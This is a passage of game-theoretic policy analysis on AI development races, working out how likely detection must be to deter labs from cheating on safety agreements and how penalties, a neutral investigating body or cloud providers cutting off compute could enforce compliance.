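Suppose a lab that cheats takes the whole prize if nobody catches it in time, and gets nothing if somebody does. If it complies, it gets a share of 1/n, where n is the number of labs. Cheating then gives it no more on average than complying if the chance of timely detection is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 50% for two labs, 80% for five and 90% for ten. This extends Gan's two-party result to more labs.

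For a 90-day run, two labs would need one finding every 4.3 months on average, five would need one every 1.9 months and ten would need one every 1.3 months. Extra observers could again make up for the shorter intervals. If the rivals' efforts were independent and they shared everything, each of the four rivals in a five-lab agreement would need only one finding every 7.5 months.

In the model in *To regulate or not*, detection doesn't help at all in a short race. With s = 1.5, all the teams would be better off working safely if cutting corners had more than a 33% chance of disaster. But safe teams prevail only if that chance is above

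1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. This is 78% for two teams and 94% for five, because a larger group is more likely to include a team that cuts corners and wins.

This formula doesn't include the chance of being found out. An exposed team loses its sales for that round, which are tiny compared with the final prize. The result stayed the same when Han and colleagues made exposed teams lose their sales in later rounds too. But the other teams in the model can never stop an exposed team from finishing, which is what timely detection is supposed to let them do.

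*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with two teams, adds penalties that slow the offender. Copying a rival's last move doesn't make a short race safer, because the unsafe team still finishes first. But if the penalty is severe enough to stop the offender, safe work prevails whenever working safely is better for both teams, even if the team imposing the penalty has to slow down by the same amount.

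With several labs, each would prefer that another took on the burden of imposing such a penalty. The agreement could instead give a neutral body the power to halt a suspected run while it investigates. A false alarm would then delay an innocent lab's training but wouldn't end the agreement. If a lab rents its chips, the cloud company could cut it off. Google and Meta own most of their chips, so they would have to give someone else a way to switch the chips off before any dispute began.
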